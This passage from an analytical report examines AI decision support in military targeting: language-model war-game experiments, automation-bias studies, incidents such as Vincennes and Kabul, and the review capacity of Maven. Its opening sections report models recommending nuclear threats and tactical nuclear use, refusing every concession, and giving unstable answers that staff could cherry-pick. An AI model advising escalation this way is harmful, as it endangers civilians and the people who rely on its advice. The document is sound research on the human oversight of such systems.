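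The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their responses on escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose a nuclear option much more often when advising some states than others. The average across models was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this variation may reflect real differences in strategy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

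The experiment's findings on consistency matter more for decision support. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees a single answer, with a rationale, and cannot tell that another run might produce a different one. Asking repeatedly can let staff choose the answer they prefer. If a model recommends an aggressive step in 20 percent of runs, a staff that asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and someone who already favours it can put it in the briefing. The experiment used a setting that makes answers vary, so a military system with a different setting might be more stable.

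Wording also affected some models. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A worried staff officer might add a sentence like that without meaning to influence the advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models acting as leaders escalated much more often. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, they chose from actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which included minor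 ones as well as surrender.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, the result suggests that a model can seem cautious in a test without time pressure and then recommend much more drastic action in an urgent crisis.

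Earlier models also tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exercise in which five models ran eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern.

None of these three exercises compared the models with human players, but Lamparth and colleagues did in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which used an invented crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They told the models to imitate a team of human players as accurately as possible. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts who played. Jensen and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the models' responses can be more aggressive. The study is the most relevant evidence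 on how people compare with models, but it concerns models from 2024, and the 2026 models may not differ from experts in the same way.

These experiments cannot predict how a real headquarters would behave. In Payne's games the model's choice took effect automatically, whereas a commander can reject a recommendation and colleagues can argue against it. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no correct answers, and experts might also have chosen nuclear threats in some of them. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might give different advice from the commercial models in the tests. Most of the scenarios also differ greatly from the daily work of deciding whether a truck is a target. The instability of the models' answers is the result most likely to matter outside the laboratory, because any staff can check for it by asking their own system the same question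 several times.

### How drafted options narrow the choice

Military planners usually prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare. When a language model drafts them, it can write each one as a complete plan with advantages, risks and a timetable. Comparing three finished plans may take ten minutes. To propose a fourth, the commander or a staff officer has to work out the forces, timing and risks, then argue for it from rough notes when the other three are already written up. Most readers will probably choose one of the three, especially late at night.

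Jensen and colleagues tested how much a fixed list of options constrained the models. They repeated some questions with "None of the above" added and asked models that chose it what they would recommend instead. The models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects. On arms control, the original options were to cooperate or not, and in 14 of 24 responses the models rejected both and proposed cooperation with conditions. Most of the alternatives were close to an option already on the list, so the original lists had not badly distorted the results. But the models could propose conditional cooperation only when they had the extra answer. Officers may respond differently from models, but a briefing with no obvious place for another answer could restrict them in a similar way.

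The options may also share a false assumption. For the Chinese ship, a model could have drafted plans to board by helicopter at dawn, board by boat at night, or disable the engines from a distance. A commander could compare them carefully and still never ask whether the cargo was nuclear, because the model wrote all three plans as if it were. The useful alternatives were to follow the ship, ask where it had loaded its cargo, or check the intelligence again. Jensen and colleagues list requests for more information among the actions missing from their multiple-choice test.

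Language models can also increase the number of options. A tired human staff might offer only one serious plan and two weak ones to make it look good, while a model can draft ten in a minute, including some that assume the intelligence is wrong. But someone has to think to ask for those, and people reading a fluent report have little reason to. Drafting plans by hand is slower, but it can reveal gaps in the evidence. An officer who has to write down how the boarding team will handle the nuclear components needs to know exactly what they are, and may discover that nobody knows.

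## How people respond to machine advice about threats

Experiments differ greatly in how readily people accept a wrong label, score or report about a target. In one, army cadets followed about 8 percent of an AI's wrong recommendations. In another, people deferred to a robot in about two-thirds of disagreements, although its advice was random. Much of the difference probably comes from whether people can check the advice and how sure they are of their own answer.

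### Relying too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output more than the evidence warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a truck labelled "ammunition resupply" although the video shows people loading grain. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a map that marks clinics with blue boxes might be missing a clinic that opened last month, and an officer who sees no box might not look for a clinic in the image. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no output to question.

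Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a system's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer might overrule a well-tested model that has correctly marked a vehicle as an ambulance because he thinks it looks like a command vehicle. According to research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people give disproportionate weight to an algorithm's failures, so one visible mistake may put an officer off a generally good system. But people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. If a model's first fifty nominations were right, the unit using it may be slow to notice when it starts to fail on a new front.

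Whether relying on a system helps depends on who is more accurate. Suppose an officer has to label vehicles "military" or "civilian" and is right in a share *p* of cases, while the system is right in a share *r*. When they disagree, the officer switches to the system's answer in a share *s* of cases, no matter which of them is right. The officer's final accuracy is then:

final accuracy = *p* + *s* × (*r* − *p*)

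Switching to the system's answer helps when the system is right and the officer is wrong, and hurts in the reverse case. The share of cases where switching would help minus the share where it would hurt is *r* − *p*, the system's accuracy minus the officer's. If an officer who is right 70 percent of the time switches in half of all disagreements, the officer's accuracy will rise to 80 percent with a system that is right 90 percent of the time and fall to 60 percent with one that is right half the time.

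The same habit can therefore be sensible with one system and dangerous with another, and officers often don't know which kind they have. To do better than the formula, an officer must defer to the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which requires some evidence about the individual vehicle. The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, whereas the law requires officers to presume a person is civilian when in doubt.

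Two other biases affect how people interpret the evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgement one sees. An officer who would have estimated from a video that 20 people were in a building might settle on ten after seeing a software estimate of eight. Because the officer has changed the software's number, this may feel like a proper check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns AI support in pathology, defines anchoring in measurable terms, as a systematic shift from the estimates people make without AI towards the AI's figure.

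Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as support for it. An officer who has read that a house belongs to a militant may see a man carrying a length of pipe and take it for a rifle. The two biases can work together when a label supplies the first belief and the officer then finds support for it. People did this long before AI, but *Bias in the Loop* cites research in which working with a biased AI amplified people's own biases more than working with other people did.

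### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Participants first practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had ten more rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

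After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In a ninth of the rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

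Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Half of the advice was right and half wrong, so it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, regardless of how accurate they were. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

People's responses to the advice also varied with how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle range and 16 percent at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. On this account, people who know nothing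 about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more understand its limits.

The finding is suggestive, but the main measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Experts who changed less often may have been better at spotting bad advice or just more stubborn. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is based on few people.

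In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they counted how often someone switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check each aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

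The cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent, and the public in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. The totals of rounds appear to include those in which the AI was right, when its advice could not have misled anyone. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of rounds with an AI is about 524 for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the published totals.

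A second analysis gives better figures for how often people follow wrong AI advice. It used only the 870 rounds across both groups in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The cadets followed an estimated 8.3 percent of the wrong recommendations and the public 18.2 percent.

Even these figures understate the effect of wrong advice on people who started with the right answer, because they include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If each group's initial answers were as accurate in the later rounds, wrong advice overturned about 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the public's. These estimates are rough because the later rounds had a time limit.

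| How often wrong AI advice succeeded | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of right answers overturned, rough estimate | 11% | 35% |

The paper also reports that algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice, occurred in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. These figures almost certainly include people who agreed with the advice. The cadets' rate represents 229 of their 516 rounds, but the AI can have been right in only about 258. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected such advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe given how well they did in practice.

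The researchers probably counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. A cadet who correctly chose "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to the AI's advice. The figures therefore do not establish how common aversion was, or support the paper's conclusion that it was more common than automation bias.

The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict errors. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they took the survey three years after the public did, by which time AI tools were far more common.

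The cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of changing, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. This habit is useful for an officer if someone gives an honest account of the testing.

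### Advice on whether to kill

People deferred to machine advice far more often when they could not check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw a series of eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

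The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and a robot introduced itself as fallible. After participants answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at a similar rate. In the first experiment, their answers were right 72.1 percent of the time initially, but only 53.8 percent of the time after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

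The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants who worked with a plain machine that answered in a text box still reversed their judgements 65.1 percent of the time when it disagreed. This result is relevant to decision support because officers usually receive it as text or symbols on a screen.

Participants also became more confident when the robot agreed with them. Among those who then kept their answer, confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and so gave no evidence that they were right. An officer could likewise become more certain when a screen confirms a first impression, without having learned anything.

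Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The participants' trust was less foolish than the percentages suggest, because they did not know that the advice was random and never found out whether they or the robot had been right. Suppose a participant was right 70 percent of the time and assumed that the robot was right 80 percent of the time. On that assumption, the robot would have been right in 63 percent of their disagreements, so switching would have been sensible. A robot that accurate would have agreed with the participant in about 7.4 of 12 rounds, compared with about 6 for the random one, a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

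Participants wrongly assumed that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, though they had no evidence for the difference. An officer who receives a new system without accuracy figures is in much the same position. Otherwise the task did not resemble real military procedures, as Holbrook and colleagues say, and the participants had no particular expertise. But they were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", which suggests that they took the imaginary killing seriously.

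Advice can also shift judgements about values, where there may be no right answer to check it against. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a command simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians meant more deaths overall.

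The adviser first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Afterwards, 49 percent of the cadets with the robot adviser and 48 percent of those with the human adviser changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. About half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed simply because somebody asked them again. Still, the result is worrying for judgements of proportionality, because many of these cadets' answers depended on the last recommendation they had read.

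### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys of serving officers suggest more caution. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that American service members generally question the merits of working in teams with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. His fuller study, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), uses an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group.

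Each officer rated trust in AI in nine invented scenarios from a large war. The scenarios varied at random in nine respects, including the AI's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. Civilian casualties and international regulation also affected their trust.

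Lushenko takes these answers as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The answers are good evidence of what officers value, but they measure stated trust, not behaviour. The scenarios also gave the AI's precision and the number of civilians killed. An officer must decide whether to approve a real strike before anyone knows how many people it will kill, and may never have seen a figure for the AI's precision. Someone who sincerely trusts only accurate systems can still follow a wrong recommendation from a system that seems accurate.

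### When the advice comes first

In the experiments with aircraft, symbols and war dilemmas, people gave their own answer before they received any advice. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been about 17 points more confident in it, on the 100-point scale, than those who gave way. In a fielded system, the label usually arrives together with the image, and the officer may be looking at that image only because software selected it. An officer who sees the label before forming a view has no such initial confidence to draw on.

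Checking is also harder, because a picture of a truck's roof can't confirm that the truck is carrying ammunition. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, anyone could confirm the answer from the shape of the wings and tail. For both reasons, the cadets' 8.3 percent is probably too low an estimate for officers who review nominations like the truck. But serving officers may know their system well and see how it performs over months, which the cadets could not do with their imaginary adviser.

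Studies that vary when people receive machine advice come from outside the military. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated court cases with support from a supposed AI system. Some received the support before making their own judgement and others afterwards. Incorrect support affected people's judgements, particularly when they received it first.

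*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with shoppers. People read an AI summary of a product either before or after reading reviews by its users. The summary had more influence on their opinion of the product and their intention to buy it when they read it first. The reviews had the same influence in either order. The summary therefore seems to have worked as an anchor, though reviews read after it could still change people's minds.

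A target file differs greatly from a product page, but the shoppers, like an officer, had a short machine-written summary and a longer body of original material. If the effect carries over, an officer who reads the summary and then watches the whole video can still correct a wrong first impression, but will start closer to the software's assessment than one who watched the video first. An officer who reads only the summary lacks the original material needed to correct that impression.

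The order of advice and judgement also affects what researchers can measure. When advice comes first, researchers can't count how often people abandon a right answer, because people gave no answer before seeing the advice. They have to compare people who received advice with similar people who did not. An army could do the same by giving some files to reviewers without the software's label. Otherwise, frequent agreement between officers and software in the log could mean that both were right or that the officers simply adopted the software's label.

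Errors of omission have received even less attention. Kahn and colleagues note that their study design could not measure these errors, because participants without advice had no opportunity to change their answers. Software that filters what an officer sees seems especially likely to cause them because, as in the clinic example, the officer never receives a wrong recommendation that they could reject.

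Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person added at the end of a process may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. She argues that rules about a human in the loop rarely consider how working with a machine changes the person's behaviour, and that people defer to machines more under the pressure and stress typical of war.

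Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people with good character and trained judgement can use systems responsibly without fully understanding them, because such people notice things that no designer could list in advance. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing.

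Their example works because the footage is enough to settle the question and the officer checks it. Experienced judgement may well help in harder cases, such as when a soldier who has spent months in a district knows that farmers there move grain at dusk. But if the system flags a man as a member of a militant group, an officer cannot rule that out by watching footage of him crossing a street. An officer's character cannot provide the missing evidence, though it may make the officer more willing to refuse without it.

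### Errors people make without AI

People often identify threats poorly on their own, so these experiments do not by themselves justify leaving AI out. In the practice rounds of the aircraft task, which had no time limit, the full public sample averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Holbrook and colleagues' participants made mistakes in about 28 and 35 percent of rounds before the robot gave any advice. These were amateurs at unfamiliar tasks, so professionals would presumably do better, but professionals have also made terrible mistakes with little or no AI.

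On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress and relied on their own judgement.

The Navy's investigation supports a slightly different account. Aegis recorded a plane climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported it as a descending F-14 fighter. The investigators thought some of them had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected, which is closer to confirmation bias than to a considered distrust of the machine. On either account, the system's information was better than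 the crew's, and relying on it more would probably have saved the airliner.

By contrast, the Patriot incidents of 2003 are evidence that automation can mislead people even without modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Hornet, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that favoured the automated settings. The incidents provide little evidence about how people judge threats without such aids.

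Of the three cases, the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 is the clearest example of human error. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport three days earlier, and American forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was helping to prepare one. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The containers that analysts saw people load into his car probably held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

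The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. Video had shown a child near the car about two minutes before the strike, though he said it was easy to miss. The analysts had hours to watch the car, far longer than the crew of the Vincennes had, but time alone did not lead to an independent look at the evidence. Once the analysts believed that the driver was a terrorist, each ordinary errand seemed to support that belief.

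Supporters of AI can fairly argue that Vincennes and Kabul show unaided judgement to be unreliable. Fear and expectation distort what people see, and critics who count only the mistakes people make with AI ignore those it might have prevented. Software that displayed "climbing, civilian code" in large letters might have made the Vincennes crew hesitate. In Kabul, a system that searched for Ahmadi's workplace might have found the aid organisation, or it might have produced a false score that reinforced the analysts' suspicions.

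Better software may reduce total mistakes while making reviewers worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch half the errors, so errors get through in 5 percent of cases. If an improved system is wrong in only 2 percent of cases and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, errors get through in 1.8 percent of cases. The second arrangement is safer overall, although its reviewers contribute very little judgement.

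However, the fact that people make mistakes does not show that a particular AI system will help. A person and a machine working together can combine their strengths or their mistakes. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A system with a lower error rate can also make more mistakes in total if it nominates more targets. If analysts nominate 50 targets and get 10 wrong, a system with a quarter of their error rate that nominates 1,000 will get 50 wrong.

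A fair test would give the same difficult cases to experienced officers alone, to the software alone, and to officers who see the software's answer first, as they would in service. It would need cases in which investigators later established the truth, including targets that the software had missed. None of the experiments on military tasks described here made that comparison.

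## How speed and volume limit review

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure two days later at a briefing transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. There are good reasons to think that volume reduces the time people spend on each target, but the figure is weaker evidence than critics of AI in targeting often suggest when they cite it as proof that nobody can have reviewed the targets properly.

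### Why 86 seconds is not the review time

War on the Rocks presents about 86 seconds as the time available per targeting decision, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided among 1,000 targets. The Cove concludes from a reported 900 strikes in the first 12 hours that human review could have taken at most 48 seconds per target.

These figures measure the average interval between strikes. They would equal the review time only if one team had reviewed every target, one after another, starting when the war did. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. Army Recognition reports that the first day's strikes drew on lists Central Command had prepared in advance.

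Teams also work in parallel. If twenty teams had shared the 1,000 targets and done all their work on the first day, each would have had 50 targets and about 29 minutes per target. If the same teams had started 30 days earlier and worked 12 hours a day, they would have had just over seven hours per target. Both cases are hypothetical, but they fit the published figure as well as 86 seconds per target does.

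The pace fell quickly after the first day. *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Central Command counted more than 1,700 targets after 72 hours, so the second and third days added roughly 350 each. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day by the fourth week. Small Wars Journal attributes the slower pace to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop new targets. Staff had to find and verify many of these later targets during the war, so a target struck in the third week may have had less review than one struck on the first day.

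To calculate the real review time, an outsider would need to know how many hours reviewers spent on the target list before and during the war, how many files they considered, including those they rejected, and how many people reviewed each file. Suppose reviewers spent 20,000 hours on 4,000 files and approved 1,000 of them. Each file then received an average of five hours of work, or one hour per reviewer if five people handled it in turn.

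The outsider would also need to know what share of the targets a person rechecked shortly before the strike. Five hours of careful review two years earlier would not reveal that a building had changed use since then. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these numbers. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether it vets its decisions adequately.

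Even an accurate average review time per target could mislead, because staff might spend days on a missile bunker and a minute on a minor barracks. Having time to check a target also does not guarantee that anyone will check it, as the strike on the Minab school showed.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of hours, and Maven's supporters say the system needs very few people. They usually cite *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. The study reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the support of more than 2,000 staff.

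Probasco based her study on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. She left quotations unattributed to protect the people she interviewed, and omitted details of the system because the military was using it in operations. Her study contains no figures for speed, number of targets or errors, so readers cannot tell what "performance" means. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which is a poor test of whether 20 people would notice a clinic or a school.

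The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either, because the 2,000 were staff who supported the cell, while the 20 were the cell itself. At least 21 companies helped build the newer system, and the count may leave out their engineers and the people who labelled its training images. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

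Later publications repeat the comparison with fewer qualifications. A 2026 summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, says a team of 20 accomplished what had required 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim, as does CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* All three rely on Probasco, so they add no independent evidence.

The claim could still be broadly right without any loss of judgement if most of the 2,000 people spent their time moving data between systems. In a 2020 exercise, passing the details of one target, an inflatable tank, to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes. Cogbill said the same step later took less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Sending coordinates should not take 12 hours, so that time could have been cut without shortening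 anyone's review.

The Army's goals are a better reason for concern. Probasco reports that its leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one. Unlike the 86-second figure, this calculation accounts for the number of people, though the Army has not said that 20 would be enough. Some targets would be easy to dismiss, such as a haystack flagged by mistake, but 72 seconds is very little time to find out what a truck is carrying.

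### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Manson reports that Maven could process 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards, which implies much faster growth than any staff could match. Hvylya, summarising an excerpt from Manson's book, attributes the figures to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and gives an earlier figure of under 100 a day. It describes all three figures as targets that American forces were "hitting", whereas GZERO Media describes what the system could process.

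The difference is important because American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets on any reported day of the war with Iran. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck on the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he meant the number of targets, American forces struck about half as many in 2003 without Maven. Manson herself says the first-day total is not necessarily due to AI.

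She also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to accept it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He had little information about why the software had flagged them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes the book's description of an officer agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

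This is one person's experience, and neither source reports how often he was wrong. If the software had marked clear pictures of tanks, a quick click may have been enough to accept a detection, and other people would still have had to decide whether to attack. But later reviewers may treat an accepted detection as verified by a person, even if the targeter accepts nearly everything.

Manson also found that people took part at six points in the decision process that Maven's developers were working with. Maven was replacing people with computers at three of those points and making the person a supervisor at a fourth, so people kept their old role at only two. A person still made the final decision to strike, but there were fewer earlier occasions for somebody to object. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work may have changed.

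### When nominations outgrow reviewers

Software can multiply nominations within a few months, while training an experienced reviewer takes years. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each file. Together they can review 160 files a day, which is enough for 150 daily nominations. New software then raises nominations to 450 a day.

If the reviewers keep to 30 minutes per file, 290 files are left over each day. After a week, 2,030 files are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly 13 days for a reviewer. By then a truck will have gone, and a building may have new occupants. Staff will therefore have to update many files before anyone can use them, which makes the queue longer.

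To clear the queue every day, the reviewers would have to spend less than 11 minutes on each file. The force could instead employ 29 reviewers, if it could find them. It could also have the software rank the nominations and the reviewers examine only the top 160. Each reviewed file would then get its full half hour, but the software's ranking would determine which targets a person considered.

Faster review can increase undetected errors more than it increases output. Suppose that a tenth of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in half an hour but only 30 percent in 11 minutes. With 150 nominations a day and half an hour for each, 15 are wrong and 6 get through. With 450 a day and 11 minutes for each, 45 are wrong and about 32 get through. Undetected errors increase more than fivefold, while nominations only triple.

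Delays can become serious even before nominations exceed what reviewers can handle, because files arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, files arrive at random at a single team, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If the team is busy for a share *u* of its time, then:

average wait = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

If reviews take 30 minutes and the review team is busy 80 percent of the time, a file waits two hours on average. If nominations then rise by just under a fifth, the team is busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait grows to nine and a half hours.

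Commanders face pressure to shorten reviews because they can see a growing queue and their superiors can ask about it, while an error missed by a hurried reviewer usually goes unseen until after the strike, if it is found at all. The pressure is greater when commanders measure progress by output. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. She counts the freedom this gave developers to change their plans as a strength, but an efficiency measure can make a careful refusal look like a delay.

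The corps' workload in supporting Ukraine varied widely. Kraus reports that in 2022 it used Maven to pass the Ukrainians 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. If the same staff worked the same hours and had prepared nothing beforehand, they had about a quarter as much time for each target on the busiest day as on a 70-target day.

### Where the saved time goes

Military leaders say that faster software improves judgement. In March 2026, according to DefenseScoop, Cooper said that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds and helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans would always make the final decisions. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgement, but offers no measurements of that quality.

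Decision-support software could plausibly give analysts more time for judgement, because much of their old work required little of it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, a target that took 100 minutes got three minutes of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, a staff can either analyse the same number of targets for 93 minutes each or keep spending three minutes on each and handle ten times as many. The time spent analysing each target therefore depends on how many targets commanders ask for.

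In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, advisers at the Red Cross, doubt that faster preparation will leave commanders more time for "tactical patience", the practice of deliberately waiting and watching before using force. They argue that people need time throughout the process, not only at the end. Planners come to understand a situation partly by working out the plan themselves, so a commander who receives a finished plan and an extra hour may still understand less than one who helped to write it.

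They also point out that software cannot speed up the events it monitors. Militaries study the "pattern of life" around a possible target, meaning who lives there, when they come and go, and where they gather. If a market opens every Friday, an analyst may have to wait until Friday to see it. Old video can help unless people's behaviour has recently changed.

War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can also take up the time the system saved. An international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer writes in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that being able to see farther and strike faster greatly increases the information people have to process.

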